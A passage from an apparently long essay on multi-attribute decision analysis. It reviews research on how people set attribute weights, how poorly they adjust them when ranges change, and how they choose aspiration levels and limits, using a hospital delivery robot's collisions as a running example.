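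Weights matter less for prediction than for choice, however. Indicators of academic success tend to go together, so a student who is strong on one is usually strong on the others, and changing the weights makes little difference. In a serious decision, an option that is strong on one attribute is often weak on another, because analysts discard any option that is worse than another in every respect. Sun and colleagues tested this situation by generating sets of five apartments, none of which beat another on every attribute, and ranking them with each participant's weights. The rankings from the two forms of the trade-off method had an average correlation of 0.69, which means that about one or two of the ten pairs of apartments in a set changed order because the analyst had asked the questions differently.

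Rough weights also fail when one attribute matters far more than another. The AHP scale stops at 9. With SMART and swing, almost everyone in the internet experiment stayed between 10 and 100 points, although the methods allowed a wider range. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suggest that people may have chosen attributes of similar importance, which would be sensible for comparing jobs. But if the worst outcome on one attribute is a death and on another a late delivery, the right ratio may be in the thousands, and a person who keeps to the usual range will be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

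Finally, robustness depends on how many options there are. With only four policies, a wide range of exchange rates led to B. If engineers can instead tune the robot continuously, and weekly deliveries equal 50 plus 20 times the square root of collisions (a curve that runs through B and C), every exchange rate leads to a different policy. The best setting has 4 collisions at the manager's true rate of 5, 5.8 at the rate of 4.2 she gave when she answered in deliveries, and 1.5 at the AHP's rate of 8.2.

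By the manager's own preferences, these mistakes are small. One is equivalent to losing about one delivery a week and the other to losing about three, because near the best setting a few more deliveries almost make up for the extra collisions. But the number of collisions differs by a factor of nearly four. Rough weights may be good enough for the manager, but they give the patients in the corridor very little assurance about how often the robot will hit somebody.

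## Do people adjust their weights when the range of outcomes changes?

The ward manager's weight of 0.5 on collisions applied to a set of options that ranged from 10 collisions a week to 1. If engineers offer her safer robots, she needs a different weight to express the same preferences. Experiments show that people usually change their weights too little. When asked only about importance, they hardly change them at all.

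### Why the weight has to follow the range

Suppose a manager at another hospital is choosing among policies that make between 70 and 100 deliveries a week and have between 0 and 10 collisions. She gives the two attributes equal weights of 0.5, which implies that 10 collisions matter as much as 30 deliveries, so one collision is as bad as 3 missed deliveries. Better sensors then cut the worst case from 10 collisions to 2. Collision scores still run from 0 to 1, but that range now covers only 2 collisions.

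Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, derived the correction she should make. Let x and y be two levels that occur in both ranges, such as no collisions and 2 collisions. The difference between them is worth as many deliveries to her as it was before. If v₁ is the old scoring of collisions and v₁′ the new one, the new weight w₁″ must satisfy

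w₁″ · [v₁′(x) − v₁′(y)] = w₁ · [v₁(x) − v₁(y)]

so w₁″ = T·w₁, where T is the old difference in scores divided by the new one. Going from 2 collisions to none used to cover 0.2 of the scale and now covers all of it, so T = 0.2. When scores follow a straight line, T is simply the new range divided by the old range.

The weights no longer sum to 1, so the last step divides each of them by their new total:

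w₁′ = T·w₁ / (T·w₁ + 1 − w₁)

For collisions this gives 0.1/0.6 = 0.167, which leaves 0.833 for deliveries. The ratio of the collision weight to the delivery weight falls to a fifth of its original value, in proportion to the range, but the collision weight itself falls only to a third. If several ranges change at once, each weight is multiplied by its own T before the division.

If the manager keeps 0.5, each collision counts five times as much as before, because the same weight now covers a fifth as many collisions. She is now giving up 15 deliveries to avoid one collision, instead of 3. Suppose the new policies offer 100 deliveries with 2 collisions, 90 with 1, or 70 with none. With equal weights, she would pick the second policy, though at her real rate of 3 deliveries per collision the first is better by the equivalent of 7 deliveries a week. Keeping the same weight is more dangerous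 when the range widens. If it goes from 2 collisions to 10, each collision counts only a fifth as much as it should.

A weight expressed per natural unit, such as deliveries per collision or the penalty coefficient λ, does not need to change when the range of outcomes changes, as long as nobody rescales the reward or the cost.

### Students who kept their weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make the correction. They taught 24 undergraduates the SMART method with an example about cars and explicitly told them to take ranges into account. The students then weighted six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a liquefied gas plant. Afterwards they repeated both tasks with a different range on one attribute. For example, the number of break-ins a year at the worst apartment changed from 20 to 15 or from 15 to 20.

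Four students could not follow the instructions, which left 40 responses from 20 people. Only 19 of the 40 weights moved in the right direction, and one was correct. The figures for individual students show that a wider range should have raised the weight by about 0.07 on average, but it rose by less than 0.01. A narrower range should have lowered the weight by about 0.04, but on average it did not fall at all.

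Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt acknowledged that the required changes were small enough for ordinary inconsistency to hide them. The mistakes in the student's revised weights also changed which option was favoured in only 3 of the 40 cases.

They therefore made the problem in their second experiment as simple as they could. They gave 69 students three cars that differed in fuel economy and weight, and supplied starting weights of 0.667 for fuel economy and 0.333 for the car's weight. They then doubled every car's mileage, which widened the range from 10–30 to 20–60 miles per gallon. The correct new weights are 0.8 for fuel economy and 0.2 for the car's weight.

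Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked 34 students whether the weights should change; 24 said no and 5 gave exactly the right answer. They gave the other group a hint that the weights had to change because the value of any specific mileage had not. This group did worse: 13 students gave weights that didn't sum to 1, 14 moved them in the wrong direction, and only 7 moved them in the right one. The researchers suspected that the hint was confusing.

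Fuel economy was also an awkward choice. A car that improves from 10 to 30 miles per gallon saves 6.7 gallons every 100 miles, while one that improves from 20 to 60 saves only 3.3. The experimenters had specified a straight-line scale in miles per gallon, so 0.8 was the right answer to their question, but a student thinking about fuel bills had a good reason to lower the weight. The 24 who saw no need to change the weight are therefore better evidence of insensitivity than the 14 who lowered it.

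### How far people fall short

Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, introduced a measure of the shortfall, the range sensitivity index (RSI). It uses the weight's odds, meaning the weight divided by the sum of all the others:

RSI = (new odds given − old odds) / (new odds required − old odds)

An RSI of 1 means full adjustment and 0 means none. The manager's old odds were 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the required odds are 0.167/0.833 = 0.2. If she lowers her weight from 0.5 to 0.4, her new odds are 0.667, and her RSI is 0.333/0.8 = 0.42.

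Von Nitzsch and Weber compared asking people directly for ratios of importance with using regression to infer the weights from people's judgments. People adjusted their weights too little under both methods, though the regression weights came closer to the correct adjustment. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives Von Nitzsch and Weber's RSI values as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34, and reports the same mean from a 2005 marketing study.

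How much people adjust their weights depends heavily on how the analyst asks for them. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) ran two experiments with direct importance weights, swing weights and trade-off weights. In one task, people compared starting salaries of $25,000 to $35,000 with holidays of either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25 days. Doubling the range of holidays did not raise its directly stated importance. Swing and trade-off weights did respond, but by less than the full amount. According to Monat, the RSI was 0.12 for direct weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off weights.

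Applied to the manager, whose range shrinks from 10 collisions to 2, these values have the following effects:

| Degree of adjustment | RSI | New weight on collisions | Deliveries per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 |
| Direct weights (Fischer) | 0.12 | 0.47 | 13.6 |
| Mean of von Nitzsch and Weber | 0.34 | 0.42 | 10.9 |
| Swing weights (Fischer) | 0.62 | 0.34 | 7.6 |
| Trade-off weights (Fischer) | 0.63–0.78 | 0.33–0.27 | 7.4–5.6 |
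| Full | 1 | 0.17 | 3.0 |

The table assumes that people make the same share of the adjustment for a fivefold change as they did in the experiments, but they may not. If they do, even the trade-off method would leave her overvaluing a collision by a factor of about two. The method had another fault in Fischer's studies, where it gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

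Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, extended the comparison to the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Lin used a "bottom-up" version, in which people evaluate the options before they weight the attributes. AHP and direct ratio weights were both significantly less sensitive to range than swing and trade-off weights, even though seeing how much the options differ before weighting the attributes should help.

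*Range And Number-Of-Levels Effects In Derived And Stated Measures Of Attribute Importance* (Verlegh, Schifferstein and Wittink, 2001) compared five measures of importance, including people's own ratings, and found that changing the range affected all five. This is evidence that people don't ignore the range altogether, although the RSI for their ratings could still be well below 1.

### Why the weights stay put

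In ordinary speech, people call an attribute important without referring to a particular difference between options. Pöyhönen gives the example of a job seeker who says that salary matters most but would not take a worse job for 10 Finnish marks more. This is consistent, because the job seeker was talking about salary in general and not about a 10-mark difference. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt similarly thought that their students treated an attribute's importance as stable from one situation to the next.

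Monat adds a social reason: people who lower the weight on safety because the options are now similarly safe may feel they are admitting that their values change with circumstances. If every proposed bridge far exceeds the safety standard, an analyst can give safety almost no weight in choosing between them. But an engineer may refuse to sign a document that gives safety a weight of 0.02, even though the weight is low only because the bridges differ little in safety.

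Another possibility is that people use a range of their own. Someone who weights the price of a car may be thinking of all the prices she has ever seen, and three similar cars on a list give her no reason to change that range. If so, her weight is meaningful, but the analyst has attached it to the wrong range. Monat found some support for this by asking 42 people to score the food at two restaurants from 0 to 10, and 88% said they had compared the two with other restaurants they knew. But people may not weight attributes the same way they score options. Von Nitzsch and Weber tested weights based on people's "intuitive range" and found them no better than the others, though Monat objects that the ranges in that test were really local ones.

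Fischer's explanation is that people adjust their weights to the range to the extent that the question makes them compare values across attributes. Swing and trade-off questions require people to make this comparison, while in direct rating and AHP they judge only importance. The explanation fits both Fischer's results and Lin's.

These accounts are compatible, since the first two explain why people's default answer doesn't change and Fischer's explains which questions get them to change it. None of them fully explains why the trade-off method still falls short. The anchoring and the preference for round numbers described in the previous section probably contribute, since both keep people near an answer they have already given.

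### Would fixed scales solve the problem?

If people don't adjust their weights when the range changes, an analyst could keep the range fixed. Monat proposes replacing local scales, which run from the worst to the best option on the list, with global scales, which run from a level the person would call terrible to one she would call excellent. These endpoints stay the same when options are added or removed, so the person can keep her importance weights.

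In Monat's example, a buyer compares three cars. The Accord costs $16,100, does 26 miles per gallon, and scores 8 for performance and 7 for style. The Saturn costs $16,000, does 23 miles per gallon, and scores 5 for both performance and style. The Cavalier costs $15,900, does 22 miles per gallon, and scores 5 for performance and 4 for style. The buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and each of the other three attributes a weight of 0.1. On the global scales, $20,000 scores 0 and $12,000 scores 10, while fuel economy runs from 12 to 35 miles per gallon. Performance and style keep their original scores out of 10.

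| Scales and weights | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local scales, weights unchanged | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.00 |
| Local scales, RSI of 0.62 for price | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 |
| Local scales, weights fully adjusted | 8.16 | 2.43 | 1.84 |
| Global scales, weights unchanged | 5.52 | 4.98 | 4.92 |

With local scales and unchanged weights, the buyer saves $200 but gets the car that is worst on every attribute except price. The Accord is best on all those attributes, so it ranks first only if the weight on price falls below 0.5. That requires an RSI of about 0.63, so even the 0.62 reported for swing weights is slightly too low.

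The last two rows show the same model in different units, and in both the Accord's lead over the Saturn is nearly ten times the Saturn's lead over the Cavalier. Global scales thus let us calculate the adjustment that people fail to make by judgment.

But this works only if the buyer's weight of 0.7 refers to the range from $12,000 to $20,000. In Monat's main experiment, 42 students and staff first named terrible and excellent levels for price and fuel economy. They were then told to weight the attributes without considering the cars on offer, and nothing in this step mentioned the endpoints. The prices they called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. Suppose a participant considers $18,000 excellent and $31,000 terrible, but then decides that only $60,000 is truly terrible. If she keeps the same weight, the value of saving $1,000 drops by more than two thirds, even though nothing has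 changed about what money is worth to her. So people who name their own endpoints must still adjust their weights when those endpoints change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had suggested much the same remedy in 1978, and they too left open how to set the scale.

The experimental evidence for global scales is modest. Global scaling ranked the Accord first for all 42 people, and swing weighting with local scales did so for 41. The methods differed more on the two weaker cars, with swing weighting ranking the Cavalier above the Saturn for 6 people and global scaling for none. Monat counts these 6 as errors, but the Cavalier was $100 cheaper and only slightly worse, so a person could reasonably prefer it. Similar experiments with televisions and guitars also measured success by agreement with the expected ranking. Monat had designed the tasks around the situation where local scales do badly,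 in which the options barely differ on a heavily weighted attribute.

Participants for whom the two methods agreed on the cars gave price a median importance weight of 0.32 and a median swing weight of 0.11. Among those for whom the methods disagreed, the medians were 0.36 and 0.33. The second group had apparently answered the swing question, which concerned a difference of $200, as if it were about the importance of price. About two thirds of all participants found importance weights easier to use than swing weights, even though importance weights were less closely connected to the decision.

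An analyst can combine the two approaches by asking swing questions about a wide, fixed range. The buyer would compare an improvement from $20,000 to $12,000 with one from 12 to 35 miles per gallon. Using swing weights with global scales counts the range once, not twice as Monat suspects, because the weight values the whole $8,000 improvement and the score shows what fraction of it each car provides. When the list of cars changes, a computer can apply Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's formula without new answers from the buyer. Harry Otway and Ward Edwards did this in 1977 for nuclear waste sites, after experts had weighted ranges often much wider than those of the actual sites.

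This protects against later changes in the list, but the first answers still have to reflect the range the analyst describes. People who answer without an analyst may not manage this. *A survey-based priority elicitation protocol for community-based resource allocation decisions* (2025) finds that swing weighting may be unsuitable for surveys about allocating resources, and proposes a protocol designed to avoid range insensitivity.

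### Do exchange rates stay constant?

In 1991, Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron studied a separate question, whether people's exchange rates stay constant when the range changes. They asked people to rate options that differed on two attributes, and worked out how much of one attribute made up for a change in the other. In most cases the range made no difference. Monat lists this result, from five of six experiments, among the evidence that people fail to adjust. But Baron (2000) explains in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that the experiments measured rates of substitution, which should not depend on the range, so most subjects were right to keep them constant.

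The exceptions involved numbers with no clear meaning of their own, such as exam marks. Ten extra marks may be worth a lot if everyone scores between 60 and 75 and little if scores run from 0 to 100, so it makes sense to look at the range. A manager would have the same problem with an unfamiliar safety metric. She would know what a collision is but could judge a "hazard score" of 40 only by comparing it with other scores.

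Later experiments were less encouraging. Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke found that ranges affected trade-offs even for simple attributes such as an apartment's distance from campus. Baron then asked 53 people to compare savings in price with savings in travel time. When they compared $10 off a CD player with an hour of travel, their answers implied that an hour was worth about $16. The implied value rose to $24 an hour when they compared $20 off with half an hour, and to $56 an hour when they compared $60 off a television with half an hour. The value of a person's time should not depend on what she is shopping for, but people seem to have judged savings partly as a proportion of the price.

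The same thing happens with safety. Baron cites a 1995 study by Michael Jones-Lee, Graham Loomes and Peter Philips, who asked how much people would pay for devices that reduce the risk of injury in a car. People offered only about 20% more for a reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for a reduction of 4 in 100,000. The larger reduction was three times the size, so they offered about 60% less per unit of risk reduction. An analyst who had asked only one of these questions could not have seen that the exchange rate depended on the size of the reduction.

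The units used to describe an attribute can also influence the answer. According to *Six of One, Half Dozen of the Other*, people distinguish more sharply between options when an attribute is expressed in larger numbers, as when a seller quotes a price per year instead of per month. A manager might likewise care more about 52 collisions a year than about one a week.

Inferring the exchange rate from choices avoids asking for a number, but a wide range can distort choices too. In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) had 1,603 people rank four work contracts. Two contracts were fixed, one of which paid more but required 12 tasks instead of 9. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of work. When contracts differed only in pay and one kind of task, the range had no detectable effect on how people ranked the two fixed contracts. When the experimenters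 added two more kinds of task, people gave extra weight to whichever attribute had the wider range. Time pressure had a similar effect even with one kind of task. People make the opposite error in weighting experiments, where a manager who keeps her old weight when the range of collisions widens makes each collision count too little. If she instead chooses quickly among complicated options, she may make each collision count too much.

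Baron's most hopeful result was that people became more consistent after seeing their own contradictions. In one experiment, 63 people compared health conditions, such as nausea for 100 weeks, with worse ones, and then compared half as much of the milder condition with the same worse one. The second answer should have been half the first, but the ratio averaged 0.526. After a computer pointed out the inconsistency and let people choose which of their answers to change, the ratio was 0.505, statistically indistinguishable from a half.

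## How do people set aspiration levels and limits?

Analysts could ask the manager how many collisions a week she would be content with, instead of asking, as they have so far, what a collision is worth. Several methods in decision analysis start from levels like this, which their advocates think suit people better than weights. Most of these methods let the person see what her levels lead to and then change them, but she can't do that when a designer fixes a cost limit before training.

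### Good enough

In the 1950s the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that people usually look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one, which he called satisficing. *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998) summarises the theory. People learn from experience what level of each outcome to aim for. They stop looking once they reach these aspiration levels, or get as close as they can if the levels are out of reach. If they reach a level easily, they may raise it, but usually not until the next decision.

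An aspiration level reflects what a person is used to as well as what she wants. A manager whose last robot had 12 collisions a week might be pleased with 6, while a colleague used to 2 would be alarmed, even if both would give up five deliveries to avoid one collision.

### Goal programming

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper turned targets into a calculation in 1961, in a method called goal programming. The person names a target for each attribute, and a computer finds the option that misses the targets by the least. The simplest version minimises

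Σᵢ (wᵢ⁻dᵢ⁻ + wᵢ⁺dᵢ⁺)

Here dᵢ⁻ is how far an option falls below the target on attribute i, dᵢ⁺ is how far it exceeds the target, and the weights wᵢ⁻ and wᵢ⁺ are zero or positive.

So the person still has to supply weights. Suppose the manager's targets are 95 deliveries and 2 collisions, and only missing deliveries and extra collisions count against a policy. If an extra collision counts as much as a missing delivery, policy B misses by 5 + 2 = 7 and A by 8, so B wins. A wins if an extra collision counts half as much, and C wins if it counts more than ten times as much. A widely used version ranks the targets and satisfies the most important one first. The robot then runs C if collisions rank first and A if deliveries do.

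A more serious fault of goal programming is that it can return an option that is not efficient, meaning that another option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Ogryczak and Lahoda (1992), in *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support*, set out to repair this. Suppose the hospital's list also includes a policy E, with 80 deliveries and 5 collisions. B is better on both counts, with 90 deliveries and 4 collisions. But if the manager's targets happen to be 80 and 5, E meets them exactly and gets the best possible score, 0, while the formula penalises B for exceeding the delivery target by ten and falling below the collision target by one. Setting the weights on these welcome deviations to zero makes B and E tie, so the computer may still return E.

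More ambitious targets do not always help. In an example from Ogryczak and Lahoda with two quantities to minimise, the targets are 0 and 3, but the first is unattainable. Goal programming can return 1 and 3, even though 1 and 2 is available. Targets set far enough beyond everything attainable guarantee an efficient result, but Wierzbicki points out that allowing only unrealistic goals removes the appeal of setting them.

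### The reference point method

Andrzej Wierzbicki and colleagues at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis developed a method that keeps the targets but changes what it means to come close to them. If the person's levels are out of reach, the computer looks for an efficient option that falls short of them about evenly. If an efficient option matches them exactly, it returns that option. If the levels can all be exceeded, it looks for an option that beats them all about evenly. Wierzbicki calls this "coming close or better" and compares the program to a perfect staff. A satisficing staff would stop work after reaching a level that turned out to be easy, while the perfect staff would go on to find something better.

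The computer does this by minimising an achievement function. One of the simplest, in Ogryczak and Lahoda's account, is

s(x) = maxᵢ kᵢgᵢ(x) + ε·Σᵢ kᵢgᵢ(x)

The gap gᵢ(x) is the amount by which option x is worse than the person's level on attribute i, and it is negative if x is better. The scaling factor kᵢ makes gaps in different units comparable. Because ε is a tiny positive number, the largest gap nearly always determines the choice.

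For the robot, the computer can divide each gap by the attribute's range, which is 30 for deliveries and 9 for collisions. The table shows each policy's larger gap for three pairs of levels the manager might name.

| Policy | Deliveries | Collisions | Levels 80 and 5 | Levels 95 and 2 | Levels 75 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| B | 90 | 4 | −0.11 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
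| C | 70 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| D | 76 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| E | 80 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

B now wins at levels of 80 and 5, where goal programming chose E. B's gaps are −10/30 = −0.33 on deliveries and −1/9 = −0.11 on collisions, and the larger of these is below E's 0. The term with ε breaks ties. A policy with 85 deliveries and 4 collisions would also have a largest gap of −0.11, but B would still win because its gaps have the lower sum.

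Now suppose the manager starts by asking for 95 deliveries and 2 collisions. No policy achieves both. The computer returns B, which would give her 90 deliveries and 4 collisions. Its gaps are 5/30 = 0.17 for deliveries and 2/9 = 0.22 for collisions. She thinks 4 collisions is too many, so she lowers her level for deliveries to 75 and asks for 3 collisions. The computer returns D, which meets both levels. She sees that avoiding one collision means giving up 14 deliveries. That is more than her exchange rate of five deliveries per collision, which she has never had to state, so she goes back to B.

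A person can reach practically any efficient option by adjusting her levels, even one like D that no weighted sum selects. Wierzbicki considers this a main advantage of the method.

The second round also shows why she needs to be able to revise. Ogryczak and Lahoda state that the function assumes a person prefers any option that meets all her levels to any option that misses one. At levels of 75 and 3, the function therefore ranks D above B. If the computer had stopped there, she would have got the policy she likes less.

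The scaling factors matter too, and the person usually doesn't choose them. Suppose she asks for 85 deliveries and 2 collisions. With all five policies included, B wins with a largest gap of 0.22, compared with 0.30 for D. If the hospital then rules out A, which was never close to winning, the ranges shrink to 20 deliveries and 4 collisions. B's largest gap becomes 0.50 and D's becomes 0.45, so D wins. The software rescaled the gaps without her input, so she may not know why the answer changed.

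### Adding a reservation level

A later version asks for two levels on each attribute. Wierzbicki (2007), in *Reference Point Approaches and Objective Ranking*, defines the aspiration level as one the person would like to achieve and the reservation level as one that should be achieved. For an attribute with aspiration level a and reservation level r, Ogryczak and Lahoda measure her dissatisfaction with an outcome q as

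- β(q − a)/(r − a) if q is better than a
- (q − a)/(r − a) if q is between a and r
- 1 + γ(q − r)/(r − a) if q is worse than r

Dissatisfaction is 0 at the aspiration level and 1 at the reservation level. Beating the aspiration level reduces dissatisfaction only slightly further because β is between 0 and 1, while dissatisfaction rises steeply beyond the reservation level because γ is above 1. The computer again minimises the largest dissatisfaction value, plus a tiny term for the rest.

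Suppose the manager hopes for at least 95 deliveries but would accept 75, and hopes for at most 2 collisions but would accept 6. With β = 0.5 and γ = 2, B's dissatisfaction is 0.25 on deliveries and 0.50 on collisions, so its score is 0.50. E scores 0.75, D 0.95, C 1.50 and A 3.00, so B is the best option because it has the lowest score.

This version removes the dependence on the menu, since the person's two levels set the scale. But the levels also set a kind of exchange rate between the attributes. The manager's levels are 20 deliveries apart on one attribute and 4 collisions apart on the other, so a gap of one collision counts as much as a gap of five deliveries. Kaliszewski, in *Weight versus reference point multiple criteria decision making methods*, notes that, in general, a pair of levels implies a weight equal to one divided by the distance between them. If the manager tightens her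 reservation level from 6 collisions to 3, a gap of one collision counts as much as 20 deliveries, and D wins. She may only have meant that 3 is the most she would accept, but she has also made each collision between the two levels count four times as much.

### Why levels might suit people better

People state a level in units of the outcome, so "four collisions a week" means the same thing to the manager, a nurse and an inspector, whereas a weight of 0.5 is meaningless without the range of outcomes it applies to. A level also concerns only one attribute, so the manager doesn't have to decide how a bruised patient compares with a late meal. Both she and an inspector can check the level against the robot's record.

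Wierzbicki (2007) adds that weighted sums misrepresent people's preferences because most people like balanced options. In a paradox that Pekka Korhonen used in discussions, someone choosing a partner scores three candidates on looks and intelligence. The first scores 100 and 0, the second 0 and 100, and the third 45 and 45. No set of weights puts the third candidate first, though many people would. Wierzbicki reports that the same problem arose nationally in Poland, where a law made public bodies publish their criteria and weights before inviting bids. Officials had to choose either the cheapest and worst bid or the best and most expensive one. Some responded by adding many side constraints, and others by adding vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction", which made the process less transparent.

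The paradox comes from the same dent in the trade-off curve that D sits in, and it is evidence against straight-line scoring more than against weights. If a score of 45 is worth 0.6 of the full value to the chooser, equal weights give the balanced candidate 0.6 and the others 0.5 each. The Polish story is an anecdote, but the officials' use of side constraints suggests that people turn to limits when they dislike the answer a weighted sum gives.

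In *Aspiration Based Decision Analysis and Support*, Lewandowski and Wierzbicki (1988) write that people learn while they use a decision support system, so analysts can't assume they arrive with fixed preferences. Both authors see interactive analysis mainly as a way to learn about an unfamiliar problem. Wierzbicki later went further and treated levels as a tool for learning, with the user free to be inconsistent. On this view, the manager named her first level to find out what would happen, so it is a mistake to ask whether it was accurate.

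The method therefore avoids a requirement that weights often fail to meet, but it is also harder to test. Analysts can check a weight against the person's other answers. If a level isn't meant to express a stable preference, they can only check whether she likes the option she ends up with, and she might like it simply because she did the searching.

Kaliszewski compared reference point methods with methods that infer weights from a person's choices between options, and found "no decisive evidence" about which kind of question suits people better. Kaliszewski guesses that comparing options suits people with some analytical ability, while naming levels suits people who decide intuitively. One kind of method can be converted into the other if the aspiration levels stay fixed and the person moves only the reservation levels. Methods based on weights have a natural stopping point, since each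 choice narrows the set of weights that fit the person's answers, whereas a person who moves levels has no such sign that she is getting closer to what she wants.

### Larichev's classification of judgments

The Soviet researcher Oleg Larichev (1987), in *New Directions in Multicriteria Decision Making Research*, broke decision methods down into the elementary judgments they require and rated each one using the results of psychological experiments. He called a judgment "complex" if people often contradict themselves when making it, or simplify it, for example by ignoring some attributes. He called it "admissible" if people make it routinely or with few contradictions, and "uncertain" if nobody had studied it. For uncertain judgments, he noted whether similar judgments suggested that they would prove admissible or complex.

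Larichev rated assigning weights as complex and concluded that the weighted sum is invalid in this respect. But he gave the same rating to working out how much of one attribute makes up for a change in another, as the trade-off method requires, and to judging which of two options is better when comparing them on several attributes. So his classification does not favour the obvious replacements for direct weights either.

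The ratings list naming a satisfactory level on one attribute as a separate judgment. *Comparison of AHP with Six Other Selection Aids*, by Olson, Mechitov and Moshkovich, applies a fuller version of the ratings, published by Larichev (1992), to seven families of methods. It reports the rating for this judgment as "uncertain relative to admissibility", meaning that there was too little research to tell whether people could manage it, but similar judgments suggested they could. That is a better rating than the one for weights, but it is a prediction by analogy.

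Olson and colleagues also write that Larichev considered people unreliable at setting aspiration levels, which is hard to reconcile with that rating. They were discussing programs such as the aspiration-level interactive method, which ask for levels on several attributes. They do not explain the difference, but perhaps people can say what would satisfy them on one attribute and struggle to name a set of levels that makes sense together.

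When they ranked the seven families by the mental effort that Larichev's ratings imply, the programs with aspiration levels came third and SMART, in which people state weights, came fifth. Their experimental subjects ranked SMART first and the aspiration programs second, although that second place rests on only casual exposure to the programs. Expert ratings of how hard a judgment is evidently don't always match how hard people find it.

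Moshkovich, Mechitov and Olson (2005) report in *Verbal Decision Analysis* that Larichev's 1992 study covered 23 judgments and found that people have much more trouble evaluating and comparing things in numbers than in words or rankings. Because a threshold is a number, this suggests asking the manager to sort a set of weekly records into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" and inferring the limit from her answers. Larichev (1987) rated sorting options into classes as admissible, provided the problem is not too large.

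Another of Larichev's observations may help explain why limits feel easy. When experimenters asked people to sort options into four classes instead of two, people simplified their strategies and began to treat some attributes as constraints. Larichev saw this as a sign of overload. A manager who says "no more than three collisions" may be stating a conviction, but she may also be using the limit to avoid thinking about how many deliveries she would give up to meet it.

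### A level to revise and a limit to keep

Nearly all the arguments for aspiration levels come from methods in which the person sees the result and tries again. A cost limit fixed before training may be the same number, but setting it wrong has different consequences.

Suppose the manager is too lenient and sets her acceptable levels at 10 collisions and 80 deliveries. The reference point method returns B, with 90 deliveries and 4 collisions, because B beats both levels by at least a third of the range. A constrained learner that maximises deliveries with a limit of 10 collisions chooses A, which has all 10. The reference point method rewards improvement beyond her levels, while the constrained problem doesn't reward keeping collisions below the limit.

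If she is too strict and asks for no collisions and 95 deliveries, the reference point method again returns B, the option with the smallest worst gap. The constrained problem has no solution, because even C has one collision a week. B is a useful answer if she only hoped for zero collisions, but not if she had a duty to patients to prevent them all. A method that always returns the nearest option therefore suits aspirations much better than obligations.

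The dialogue also gives people the information they need to choose a sensible level. In Wierzbicki (2007), the program shows the person the range of each attribute before she names any levels, and each round then shows her what one set of levels leads to. Someone who fixes a cost limit in advance may base it on what she is used to, as Simon's theory suggests, and any error in that limit stays in the final policy. Theodor Stewart has simulated how biased goals affect the outcome even when people can revise them.

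Designers could restore part of the dialogue by training policies under several limits and letting the manager compare the results. They would need a simulator or short training runs, since each round with a real robot could mean weeks of collisions. They would also have to establish which limits she can revise. If she relaxes a limit from 3 to 4 after seeing what she would have to give up to meet it, she has learned something about her preferences if the 3 was an aspiration, but has broken a promise if she had guaranteed it to patients.

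## How reliable are the limits people state?

A limit that a designer fixes before training has to suit the manager when she states it, and she should still stand by it when shown a policy that slightly exceeds it but makes many more deliveries. In experiments, however, people tend to set levels too close to whatever number they start from, and many abandon a limit when an attractive option breaks it.

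### Levels that stay near the starting point

Anchoring can distort levels as well as weights. For the robot that engineers could tune continuously, the manager's best limit was 4 collisions a week. If her last robot had 12 collisions a week and she moves only halfway from 12 to 4, she will state a limit of 8. By her own preferences, this mistake is as bad as losing 3.4 deliveries a week, but the robot hits people twice as often as it would at her best limit.

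Researchers can test for anchoring most cleanly when the right level can be calculated, as in the stock-ordering task that Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) studied. Suppose a shopkeeper has one chance to order goods for a short season. She buys each item for €3 and sells it for €12, unsold items are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 300. She should keep adding items until the chance of selling the next one falls to 3/12, which means ordering 225. Someone who starts from the average demand of 150 and adjusts too little might order 180.

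Cachon and Schweitzer found signs of this insufficient adjustment and of a wish to keep orders close to actual demand. Feedback and training did not reduce the errors, so a few trial rounds may not correct a manager's first limit either. However, a shopkeeper learns only how one order turned out in one season, while a manager with a table of policies can see the whole trade-off at once.

People also choose poor levels when real money depends on their choice. Bhargava and Hyde (2023) analysed the choices of 20,133 employees at 18 large firms, who picked their own performance goals and earned a reward only if they reached them. Nearly half chose a lower goal than the one with the highest expected payoff, which cost them on average 46% of their potential rewards. Stakes ranged from $69 to $4,500, and neither higher stakes nor experience eliminated the problem. The employees were overconfident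 about their own productivity, so pessimism doesn't explain the low goals. This is good evidence that people who know their work well can still pick the wrong level, although a personal sales goal is very different from a safety limit.

Stewart (2005), in *Goal programming and cognitive biases in decision-making*, used simulated decision makers to study how much cognitive biases worsen the results of goal programming. Each simulated decision maker had true preferences against which the results could be compared. Stewart scored every attribute from 0 to 1, drew the weights at random between 0.2 and 1, and rescaled them to sum to 1, so no weight was more than five times another.

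Each attribute also had a random reference level between 0.2 and 0.5, below which the person regarded an outcome as a loss. Losses made up between 20% and 50% of the attribute's total value. For example, with a reference level of 0.3 and a loss share of 0.4, the worst 30% of the scale accounts for 40% of the value. The value curve bent more sharply below the reference level than above it, in line with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses.

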